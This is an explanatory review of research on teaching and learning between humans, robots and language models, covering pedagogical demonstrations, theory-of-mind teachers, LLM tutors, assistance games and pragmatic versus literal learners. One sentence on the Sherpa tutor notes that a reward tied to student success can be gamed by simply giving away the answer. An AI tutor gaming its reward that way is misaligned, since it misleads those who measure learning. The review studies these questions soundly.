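The same calculation works for goals if the demonstration replaces the player's experience. Suppose the plain red and plain blue blocks are a little way apart, and the teacher puts the striped blue block between them, close to both. This achieves two possible goals, bringing the red and striped blocks together and bringing the two blue blocks together. If the teacher also says "red next to blue", the instruction could refer to the red and striped blocks or to the two plain ones. Each signal is ambiguous alone, but only the goal of bringing the red and striped blocks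 together fits both.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) applied a similar idea to a robot arm that hands someone a coffee mug. If a person says "stay away" and demonstrates a path that bends around a laptop, the robot can infer that they meant the laptop. A language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one and suggests a clearer instruction. It then lists which parts of the scene matter, and training penalises the robot's reward model if its output changes when irrelevant parts change. The method outperformed earlier approaches that combined language with demonstrations by up to 15%, and needed up to 4.7 times less data.

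A second signal does not always improve accuracy, though. In one experiment in *QuickLAP* (2025), a robot learned a person's preferences from physical corrections, from language or from both. Its average error was 0.102 with corrections alone, 0.043 with language and 0.044 with both. The "language" version also used some information from the corrections, because the language model that interpreted the person's words received a description of the corrections too.

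## Teachers that adapt to a particular learner

A demonstration that is clear to one learner can be ambiguous to another. Suppose the learner in the blocks example cannot tell red from green, and the teacher moves the green block beside the blue one to convey "blue beside green". The learner can rule out "all three together" but cannot tell whether the green or the red block moved. If "blue beside red" is also a possible goal, the learner gives each of these two goals a probability of 1/2.

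The pedagogical teacher of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues would not detect the problem. It evaluates a demonstration using its own policy, which distinguishes the colours. It also finishes training before it interacts with the learner, so the learner's wrong guesses never change how it demonstrates a goal.

The choice of demonstration also depends on what the learner already knows. In the original example with two goals, a learner that already knew the goal was not "all three together" would understand either demonstration, so the teacher could use whichever was easier.

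### Inferring what a learner wants and sees

In *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Grislain, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2023) built a teacher that watches the learner before teaching it. *Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what others want, know and perceive. Here the learner already has its own goal, and the demonstration shows it where things are.

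The learner moves around a grid with four locked doors in different colours and a matching key for each. Its goal is to open one particular door as quickly as possible. Some learners see the whole grid, while others see only a square of 3×3 or 5×5 cells in front of them. The teacher knows neither the goal nor the size of the view. It watches the learner in an 11×11 grid, then chooses a demonstration for a 33×33 grid.

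The teacher considers all 12 combinations of a goal g and a view v. After each action a, it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in (g, v) ∝ old belief in (g, v) × π̂(a | o, g, m)

Here π̂ is the teacher's model of the learner's policy, o is what a learner with view v would see at that moment, and m is what such a learner would have discovered about the grid so far. The teacher has to keep a separate m for each view. For example, a learner that walks away from a purple key on the far side of the grid may have a different goal, or it may be looking for that key but unable to see it.

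The teacher then scores each available demonstration d:

expected utility of d = Σ belief in (g, v) × R(g, v | d) − c(d)

R is the reward the teacher expects that learner to earn after seeing d. That reward is close to 1 if the learner opens its door quickly and 0 if it never does. The penalty c rises with the length of the demonstration, up to 0.6 for the longest, which covers all eight keys and doors.

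### What the teacher gained from watching

Grislain and colleagues compared two versions of this teacher with several alternatives, using 400 trials for each size of view. One version had an exact copy of the learner's policy. The other assumed only that the learner fetches its key first, heads almost directly for anything it has located, and otherwise moves at random. The table gives the average utility, which is the learner's reward minus the teacher's cost. "Full" means the teacher watched a whole episode, and "ten" means it watched only the first ten actions.

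| Teacher | 3×3 view, full | 3×3 view, ten | 5×5 view, full | 5×5 view, ten | Whole grid, full | Whole grid, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told the learner's goal, view and policy | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exact model of the policy | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Approximate model of the policy | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Same demonstration for all, best average utility | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
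| Same demonstration for all, full tour | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

After a whole episode, the teacher with the exact model did about as well for learners with narrow views as one that had been told everything. Adapting mattered less for learners that could see the whole grid, since they needed no help to find their keys. The full tour always carries a penalty of 0.6, so learners must have earned about 0.9 after seeing it. The tour taught them nearly everything they needed, but the penalty cancelled most of the benefit.

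When the teacher had observed only ten actions, using the approximate model was worse than using no model. For learners with a 3×3 view, its demonstrations took slightly more effort than they were worth, and showing every learner the full tour would have been better. In one of Grislain and colleagues' examples, a learner with a 3×3 view, whose goal was the purple key, approached the yellow key while exploring. The teacher inferred that the learner's goal was the yellow key and that it could see the whole grid.

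The approximate model makes this kind of mistake easily because it assumes that a searching learner moves at random. With three possible movements (turn left, turn right or go forward), a step towards the yellow key can be up to three times as probable for a learner that sees and wants that key as for one that is still searching. Four such steps could favour the wrong conclusion by about 80 to 1. A later step away from the key would almost rule that conclusion out, which helps to explain why watching a whole episode repaired most of the damage.

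The utility formula can handle uncertainty about the learner if the teacher's estimate reflects it. In the same example, the exact model accounted for the fact that a learner heading for yellow would have taken a different path. After ten actions it had identified the 3×3 view with certainty but not the goal, so it would have picked the demonstration with the best average result for learners with that view.

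### When caution is too expensive

In one case from a smaller experiment by Grislain and colleagues, the teacher is justifiably uncertain and the learner still gets the wrong lesson. The experiment was inspired by a 2018 study by Gweon, Shafto and Laura Schulz, in which children showed only some of a toy's functions to a learner who had already played with a similar toy. The artificial version has 20 buttons, three of which play music. Some learners believe that exactly one, two or three buttons are musical, and others have no expectation. The teacher watches 40 presses, then reveals one, two or three musical buttons, or the whole toy, with a penalty of 0.03 per button. The learner's reward is 1 if its next press plays music and 0 if not.

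A learner that expects three musical buttons needs to see only those three. A learner with no expectation remains unsure about the other 17 after the same demonstration, and in this experiment an unsure learner presses at random, so it scores 0.15 on average. Sometimes the two behave identically while the teacher is watching, so the teacher assigns each a probability of 1/2. Showing three buttons then has an expected utility of (1 + 0.15) / 2 − 0.09, or about 0.49, whereas showing the whole toy has a utility of 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The teacher therefore shows three, even though a learner with no expectation will then press at random. The teacher would have to be at least 60% sure that it faced such a learner to justify showing the whole toy.

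### Learning from the learner's responses

Grislain and colleagues' teacher stops learning about the learner once the lesson begins, but a teacher can also keep learning from the learner's responses. Suppose the teacher in the blocks example thinks there is a 10% chance that its learner is colour-blind and cannot tell red from green. After demonstration 2, a colour-blind learner guesses the wrong goal 50% of the time, and a learner that sees the colours does so 5% of the time. One wrong guess therefore raises the teacher's estimate that the learner is colour-blind from 10% to 53%, while one right guess lowers it only to about 5.5%.

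People adapt their teaching to the learner. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Adaptive Teaching*, Chen, Palacci and colleagues (2024) modeled a teacher who must infer what the learner already knows, and tested the model in two online experiments with 312 adults. Teachers took learners' background knowledge into account when choosing examples, and changed their examples in response to feedback. Learners gave more feedback when the examples departed from their background knowledge. If learners give feedback mainly when an example doesn't fit what they know, a teacher can treat silence as a weak sign that the lesson is working.

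A learner can do still more if it models the teacher. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes an artificial learner that estimates what its human teacher believes about it and gives feedback when those beliefs seem wrong. People gave this learner more informative teaching and tended to need fewer actions to finish successfully. They also rated its feedback as the most useful, but were not reliably more confident in their teaching.

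Adapting to a learner's responses does not always help, even in theory. *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) studies learners that discard every hypothesis an example contradicts and then move to one of those remaining. If the learner chooses at random, or by a fixed ranking of all the hypotheses, a teacher that adapts finishes no sooner than one that plans its examples in advance. Adapting matters when the learner's next guess depends on its current one. A learner that prefers small revisions, for instance, needs different examples depending on its current guess.

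### Language models that choose lessons for a learner

A teacher can also use students' mistakes to work out which examples they need. A pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators needs a different example from one who sometimes forgets to find a common denominator. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) compared language models with a probabilistic teacher that infers what a student has believed so far and chooses examples to make the student's later beliefs correct. The probabilistic teacher did better than the language models at teaching simulated students about fractions, English word forms and mathematical functions. With human students, both kinds of teacher did better than randomly chosen examples.

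Later language models often choose well when the problem is small. In the route-finding task of Harootonian and colleagues, most models resembled a careful teacher that makes almost the same calculation as Grislain and colleagues' teacher, but without the cost term. The problems that people found hard to teach were also hard for seven of the models, with correlations of about 0.76 to 0.89.

Liu and Wu (2026), in *Teaching the Harness*, test more directly whether modelling the learner helps. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short procedures for a weaker student, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which ran in software that limited it to ten rounds of actions. The teacher recorded where the student failed, proposed reasons, and tested them with tasks that varied one property, such as the number of items in an inventory. It then wrote lessons for the weaknesses it had found and kept only those that improved the student's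 results on practice tasks. A second teacher saw the student's failures and wrote and tested lessons in the same way, but it had no model of the student and could not run the tests that varied one property.

| Tasks | No lessons | Teacher without a learner model | Teacher with a learner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 53.1% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| Inventory | 70.8% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| Arithmetic | 80.2% | 86.5% | 84.4% |
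| Python code | 92.7% | 87.5% | 94.8% |
| Multi-stage file work | 78.1% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| All tasks | 75.0% | 81.0% | 86.5% |

The teacher with a learner model did better than the one without in all four runs, though the smallest lead, 0.83 percentage points, is one extra success in 120 attempts. The learner model helped most where the student tended to run out of actions or miss part of the task. In another experiment, the teacher without a learner model told a small student, Qwen3-8B, to check the stock of each item in turn, and the student failed every inventory task. The teacher with a learner model told it to fetch all the stock levels in one query, and it succeeded 92% of the time.

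Lessons also suited the student they were written for. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash exchanged lessons, each did better with its own.

Liu and Wu also gave the teacher a false description of the student. None of the 48 lessons it proposed passed the practice test, and the student performed about as well as an untaught one. Grislain and colleagues' teacher had no such check, so its mistaken beliefs directly affected which demonstration it chose. Testing a lesson on the learner before relying on it limits the harm from a wrong model of the learner, but the learner must be able to attempt the same task repeatedly, with and without the lesson.

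All these studies concern how to choose a signal for a particular learner, but only some of the signals convey a goal. The lessons in *Teaching the Harness* instead explain how to do a task the student has already been given.

### An invented taxonomy

Other research on language models concerns tutoring in general. *Teaching LLMs Naturally* (Patania, Annese and colleagues, AAMAS, 2026) compared teaching styles and examined whether a language model can learn new facts through dialogue, how the teaching style affects what it can reproduce, and whether accurate recall helps it use the facts.

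GPT-4o played both teacher and learner. The 50 facts covered the diet, habitat, body form, movement and social structure of ten alien species. Each dialogue had 40 turns, and the learner summarised its understanding after every turn by the teacher. Ten sets of instructions told the teacher to explain general categories before specifics, to build up from examples, to ask questions, to answer them, or to combine these methods. Another learner received the facts as a glossary, with no dialogue. Each learner then tried five times to reproduce the taxonomy.

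| Style of teaching | Facts reproduced, first taxonomy (of 50) | Facts reproduced, three taxonomies (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-down explanation | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| Explanation with pauses for the learner's questions | 50.0 | 39.9 |
| Learner's questions only | 22.6 | 25.2 |
| Bottom-up, from examples | 0.2 | 20.9 |

Patania and colleagues conclude that dialogue teaches better than the glossary, and that social interaction, rather than exposure to the facts, explains the difference. Their results only partly support this. The condition that appears to be the glossary, labelled "expert_with_text" in their chart, scored 19 facts. Two styles of dialogue scored lower, the bottom-up style and one in which the teacher asked the questions (16.2). The number of facts that came up in a dialogue also correlated at 0.89 with the number the learner could reproduce, so exposure may explain much of the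 difference between styles.

The apparent glossary score may also understate what that learner knew. The learner matched only two of the five category names, which capped its score at 20. It reproduced 17 of the 26 descriptive terms but put only 8 under the right category, so it probably listed some correct facts under other headings.

The learners played Twenty Questions with eight candidate species to test whether they could use the facts. A model given the full taxonomy typically needed five questions, and six of the ten styles produced learners that were not significantly worse. Recall accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the number of questions needed (−0.04).

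The teacher's style was fixed before each dialogue, and the learner was always the same model. The experiment therefore shows that some styles convey more facts to GPT-4o than others. It does not test whether a teacher benefits from working out what its learner needs.

### Tutoring a student whose state changes

The review *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) argues that the important question for a tutor is whether its estimate of the student changes what it does next. TeachArena, a benchmark introduced in *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), partly measures this. In 100 of its 354 tasks, a model tutors a simulated student over several turns. Another language model, Qwen3-Max, plays the student according to a profile of the student's knowledge, misconceptions and motivation. The tutor sees the student's replies but not the profile.

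The 17 models scored between 0.68 and 0.77 out of 1 on these tasks, with Claude Opus 4.8 highest. They averaged 0.89 on separate tasks that supplied all the evidence and asked for a single teaching decision. In one of those, two students both score 3 out of 10, but one keeps failing and needs help, while the other is improving on hard material and should be left to continue. Scores on these single decisions correlated only weakly with tutoring scores (rank correlation 0.24).

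Fifteen of the 17 models did worst with the type of student who cooperates but keeps asking for shortcuts or confirmation of an answer. The average score was 0.70 with this type and 0.76 with the other five. Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the models are too helpful, because assistants normally learn to answer quickly and a tutor sometimes has to hold back. In one dialogue about a medical test, the student worked out that a positive result meant a 1 in 6 chance of disease. The tutor then explained that most positive results were false, and lost credit for supplying a conclusion the student could have reached.

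The tutoring score combines adaptation with accuracy, clarity and tone, so a model can score low without misjudging the student. A simulated student may also respond differently from a real one.

Training could make tutors more adaptive. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a teacher model on several types of simulated student without revealing which type it faces, so the teacher has to infer the type from the student's replies. Its reward depends on how much the student's chance of solving the problem increases. Such a reward needs some safeguard against giving the answer away, because a student who has just heard the answer will also do better on the test.

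## Teaching while acting together in assistance games

People often have to convey a goal while they are already working towards it, instead of explaining it first as a tutor can. When two people cook together and one starts chopping tomatoes, she makes progress on dinner and also gives the other a clue about what it will be. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of this kind of cooperation, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and share a goal that only the human knows.

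Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that later work builds on. (The title was their name for the game.) It has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- transition probabilities, which depend on what both players do
- a set of possible goals θ, with prior probabilities that both players know
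- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and the goal, and which both players receive
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

The human learns θ at the start. The robot never observes θ directly, but it sees the human's actions and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule. A solution is a pair of strategies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected total reward.

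The artificial teachers of Caselles-Dupré and colleagues needed an extra reward for being clear. In an assistance game, the shared reward is enough to motivate teaching, because a robot that knows the goal can help more. The shared reward also limits how much teaching is worthwhile, since the human gains nothing by revealing the goal if the robot would do the same thing whatever the goal was.

### Why acting as if alone can teach badly

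A lesson followed by practice is a special case of an assistance game in which the human acts first and the robot then acts alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to show that a human who simply does the task well may not be giving the best lesson.

In their example, the two players make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that only the human knows. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

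A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A robot that sees two staples knows only that θ is below 0.5. If all values were equally likely beforehand, its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

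| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on its own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. The same choice is better overall whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 to 0.554). The robot in this calculation is a literal learner that expects the human to act as if alone, yet the human does better by acting differently.

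If every θ is equally likely, teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the outcome just for people who value the two items almost equally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated robot in a grid. The human steered the robot for the first half of the time, and the robot then started again from a random position and steered itself. In their example, a human who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, whereas a human who was teaching visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and collected more reward when it learned from teaching demonstrations.

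### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

The robot in those examples did not expect to be taught. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out how both players should behave when the robot does expect it. They adapted the teaching model of Shafto and colleagues so that the human's goal is to get the task done, and informing the robot is only a means to that.

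In their version, the robot acts first on each turn and the human responds. Let b be the robot's belief about the goal, and let Q be the total reward that the team can expect after a given pair of actions. The human chooses action a_H with probability

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The number β measures how rational the human is. Like α in Shafto and colleagues' rule, it makes the best choice more likely as it grows. After seeing a_H, the robot updates its belief:

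b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

The first equation makes the human a teacher, because Q includes the help that a better-informed robot will give later. The second makes the robot pragmatic, because the likelihoods come from a human who chooses actions with that help in mind. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected Q, given its belief.

The two equations depend on each other, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when the human would choose that action. Fisac and colleagues solve them together, working backwards from the last turn. If there is more than one solution, the players also need a convention, as in the three-goal example of Wang and colleagues.

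Their test was a simulated cooking task. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast. In one case, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes the goal is salad. On the second turn, the human does nothing. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot fails to work out the recipe from the same actions.

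With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right one this often:

| Human's rationality | Human acts as if alone, literal robot | Teaching human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped little when the human was very erratic, because neither kind of robot could learn much from the human's actions. The human and the robot both change between the table's conditions, so the results do not show which change made the difference.

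Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separately varied the human's behavior and the robot's expectations of it in a similar game. Averaged over four kinds of robot, pairs made the right recipe 94% of the time when a rational human taught and 70% when a rational human did not. With a more erratic human, these figures fell to 91% and 41%. A rational human who taught succeeded every time even with a robot that expected a rational human to act as if alone. In this game, most of the benefit came from the human's teaching.

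Teaching also doesn't always delay the task. In one of Malik and colleagues' examples, a sandwich takes one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. Each player can prepare one portion per turn, and the robot starts with meat. On that first turn, a human who is teaching prepares tomatoes if the goal is soup and nothing if it is a sandwich. The pair can still finish the sandwich on the second turn because it needs only three portions.

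### Do people teach a robot they are working with?

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other was an "observer" that would only watch. With two, three or four possible recipes, participants did about equally well with both robots. When there were five, they succeeded significantly more often with the student. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student.

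Each person tried each number of recipes only once with each robot, so the result for five recipes is based on 12 attempts per robot. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. If people generally do this, a robot designed to expect teaching will often be right, but these participants knew that at least one of the robots was there to be taught.

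### When a literal robot cannot be corrected

A good teacher could compensate for a literal robot in the cooking game. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac describe a simple game in which this is impossible.

A human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two are already stacked, and each player will add one more, the human first. The low shape has both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape has one at the side and one on top. The human does not care where on the table the shape stands or which way it faces, so only two actions matter, "side" and "top". Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

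The literal robot assumes that the human acts as if alone. Someone building the low shape has to place a block at the side. Someone building the tall shape can place either block first, and so chooses the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the low shape is b, then after a side placement its belief in the low shape is

b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

A literal learner made the same calculation after demonstration 1 in the earlier blocks example, where a prior of 1/2 gave a posterior of 2/3. With a prior of 0.2, the posterior is only 1/3. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. The robot cannot exceed it by assuming a more rational human, because the formula already assumes a human who never makes a mistake.

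The ceiling matters because the robot acts on its belief. With a belief of 1/3 in the low shape, it expects 2/3 of a point from placing another block at the side and 4/3 from placing one on top, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human placed a block on top instead, the robot would be certain that the goal was the tall shape and would complete it with a block at the side. A human who wants the low shape therefore gets the tall one either way. The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3.

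Ceilings like this appear whenever an action that is best for the true goal is also one of the best for another goal. If the true goal has k equally good actions and its only rival has m, and the rival's include all of the true goal's, the ceiling is

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

When k and m are equal, the robot learns nothing from the action, and its belief stays at b. A larger m raises the upper limit on that belief, but the limit is always below 1.

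### How one round of reasoning removes the ceiling

The remedy is the same round of reasoning that produced the pragmatic learner in the earlier blocks example. The pragmatic robot imagines a human teacher who expects the robot to be literal, and interprets the real person's placement as if that teacher had chosen it.

The teaching human has to predict how the literal robot will respond to each placement. Lazarski and Fisac assume that this imagined robot has its own rationality parameter and usually picks the better action but sometimes errs. If that parameter is 1 and the prior for the low shape is 0.2, their formulas give the following values.

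| Human's placement | Literal robot's response | Expected points if the goal is the low shape | Expected points if the goal is the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side 34%, top 66% | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | Side 88%, top 12% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the low shape should place a block at the side, since a block on top would be wrong. Someone who wants the tall shape could start with either block, but the top one is better because it removes any doubt the literal robot has about the goal. When the pragmatic robot sees a block placed at the side, it infers that the goal is the low shape, because a person who wanted the tall shape would have started with the top block. It then adds the second block at the side, completing the shape the person wanted.

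The robot becomes completely certain only if the human is perfectly rational. For less rational humans, the same formulas give these results, again with a prior of 0.2:

| Human's rationality (β) | Chance that someone who wants the tall shape places at the side | Robot's belief in the low shape after a side placement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.95 |

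The pragmatic robot builds the low shape only if its belief exceeds 1/2, which requires a β of about 2.7. At a β of 1, it does no better than the literal robot.

The result also depends on how often the imagined robot makes mistakes. A literal robot that never erred would complete the tall shape after either placement, so a human who expected this would have no reason to prefer one placement to the other, whichever shape they wanted. Occasional errors make one placement better than the other, but the rarer the errors are, the smaller the difference is and the more rational the human must be to act on it. If the imagined robot's rationality rises from 1 to 5, the human's β has to rise from about 2.7 to about 20 before the pragmatic robot will build the low shape.

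### The conditions for the one-round result

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies in any game that meets two conditions:

- **Distinct actions.** The teaching human's best actions for one goal never overlap with those for another.
- **No cost.** After any of these actions, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the beginning.

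The proof is short. The first condition means that the human's action identifies the goal, so the robot knows it from then on. The second means that the team loses no reward by using that action as a signal. The pair therefore gets as much reward as a fully informed team would, and no strategies can do better. Since the players share one reward, neither could gain by switching strategies.

The block game meets both conditions for any prior strictly between 0 and 1. The paperclip game fails the second, because a human with a θ of 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send the better signal. Teaching is still worthwhile in that game, but the theorem does not cover it.

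The first condition also requires at least as many human actions as goals. In some games, one action is best for several goals, so observing it narrows down the possible goals without identifying the right one. Lazarski and Fisac leave these games for future work.

For games that qualify, the calculation is fast. The algorithm finds the teaching human's best actions for each goal, then checks for overlaps and for lost reward. If either check fails, it reports that the method does not apply. Its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, which is 2 × 2 × 2 in the block game. The calculation takes about as much work as planning for a robot that already knows the goal.

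General methods for assistance games are much slower. In the original approach, the planner considers every rule that assigns a human action to each goal. With three actions and six recipes as goals, there are 3⁶, or 729, such rules. Malik and colleagues avoided checking every rule by calculating the human's best action directly from the robot's plan, which cut the time for a game with three recipes from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. But their method still has to plan over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold, which becomes impractical in larger games.

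Lazarski and Fisac call the pragmatic robot *corrigible*, meaning that the human can convey and achieve any of the possible goals, whatever the robot believed at first. In AI safety, the word usually describes a system that does not resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. The literal robot is incorrigible in Lazarski and Fisac's sense when b is below 1/3, although it is trying to help and has no incentive to resist. Even the pragmatic robot is corrigible only for goals on its list, because no action can raise a probability that starts at zero.

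The evidence so far is mathematical. The theorem describes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, and the only test is a set of calculations for the block game, with different priors and values of β and no human participants. A real person who wanted the tall shape might start at the side without thinking about the robot, and a robot that mistakes this for teaching will build the wrong shape.

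### Larger games

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds without agreeing beforehand on what any action means. The human's preference can change every round, and the assistant sees only the human's action before choosing its own. The researchers found efficient learning methods that eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held assumption in the theory of computation is false. Their solution relies partly on the human changing strategy rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn what each action means.

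A designer can avoid some of the difficulty by not solving for the human's strategy. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house that the assistant has never seen. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses and only about 20,000 actions, so no single action could identify the goal. The researchers recorded five people building houses, trained a model to imitate them, and added some planning to make the model as competent as the people. They then trained the assistant to work well with this model. The assistant learned to predict the house and the human's next action, and used these predictions to plan.

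With the simulated human, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of blocks that the human had to place or break from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others.

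This assistant needs recordings of people doing the task, but it does not need a theory of how people teach, because any teaching they do is already in the recordings. The pragmatic robot in the block game needs no recordings, but it relies on people reasoning as the theory describes.

A robot can also take the initiative in learning a person's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that steers a shared cooking task towards points where different meals require different next steps, so that the person's next action reveals the goal.

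If the players can talk, the robot can ask about the goal. After a side placement in the block game, the literal robot with a prior of 0.2 expects 4/3 points if it acts at once and 2 points if it first learns the goal. A question is therefore worth asking if the burden on the human is worth less than 2/3 of a point. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to assistants based on language models. The assistant generates several guesses about what the user wants, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action.

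In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted without asking, since a correction would provide the same information as an answer. A language model simulated the users in these tests, and real users may be less willing to answer questions or correct mistakes.

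## What happens when teacher and learner misjudge each other

A pragmatic learner gains from its extra reasoning only if the teacher chose the signal to inform the learner. If the teacher was just doing the task, the learner mistakes a chance movement for a hint.

In the earlier version of the blocks example, goal A ("blue beside green") has a prior of 0.7, which we assume matches how often it actually comes up. After demonstration 1, a literal learner gives A a probability of 0.54 and so picks it. A pragmatic learner expects a teacher with goal A to give that demonstration only 35% of the time, while the literal learner expects 50%, so the pragmatic learner gives A a probability of 0.45 and picks goal B ("all three together").

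Both learners pick A after demonstration 2. The literal learner therefore picks A every time, while the pragmatic learner's accuracy depends on the teacher.

| Teacher | Literal learner's accuracy | Pragmatic learner's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 70% | 65% |
| Pedagogical (α = 1) | 70% | 75.5% |

Pragmatism lowers a learner's performance by 5 points with a naive teacher and raises it by 5.5 points with a pedagogical one. It improves average performance only if at least about 48% of teachers are pedagogical.

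### Which mistake costs more

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer for a robot that does not know whether a person is teaching it. In their example, the robot watches someone walk to learn whether the grass is off limits. If walking on the grass is allowed, a naive person chooses between grass and pavement at random, while a pedagogical person takes the grass to show that it is allowed. When someone keeps to the pavement, a pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, becomes too confident that the grass is off limits if the person was naive. A literal robot, which assumes the person is naive, is not confident enough if the person was teaching.

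Their theorem covers any game in which the teacher and learner share a payoff, such as the learner's accuracy. It has three premises:

1. The pragmatic learner responds as well as possible to the pedagogical teacher, so no other learner does better with that teacher.
2. The pedagogical teacher does at least as well with a literal learner as the naive teacher does. It need not be a perfect teacher.
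3. The literal learner responds as well as possible to the naive teacher, so no other learner does better with that teacher.

Together these rank the four pairings from best to worst, with ties possible: pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner, pedagogical teacher and literal learner, naive teacher and literal learner, and naive teacher and pragmatic learner. So of the two mismatched pairs, the one with the pragmatic learner never does better.

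However, the mismatched pairs contain different teachers, and a designer usually chooses only the learner. The theorem shows that a literal learner's results fall between the pragmatic learner's best and worst. It does not show that a literal learner does better on average. That depends on how many people teach and how much is at stake in each case.

In the earlier table for equally likely goals, the pragmatic learner scored 0.70 with a naive teacher and the literal learner only 0.67, which seems to contradict the ranking. But those scores were the average probability that the learner assigned to the true goal, a measure that rewards overconfidence. A learner that put all its belief on the more likely goal would have scored 0.75, so the literal learner was not responding optimally and premise 3 did not hold. If we count correct guesses instead, the two learners tie.

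### A test on people's demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then used demonstrations from 60 people who played the coloured-tile game of Ho and colleagues. Some of these people were just playing, while others were teaching a second player. Each robot guessed which of the three colours were safe.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were teaching, which the theorem does not predict. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that pragmatism brought no visible benefit. With simulated teachers that followed the cognitive model exactly, the pragmatic robot did best, so the lack of benefit with real people came from how they differed from the model.

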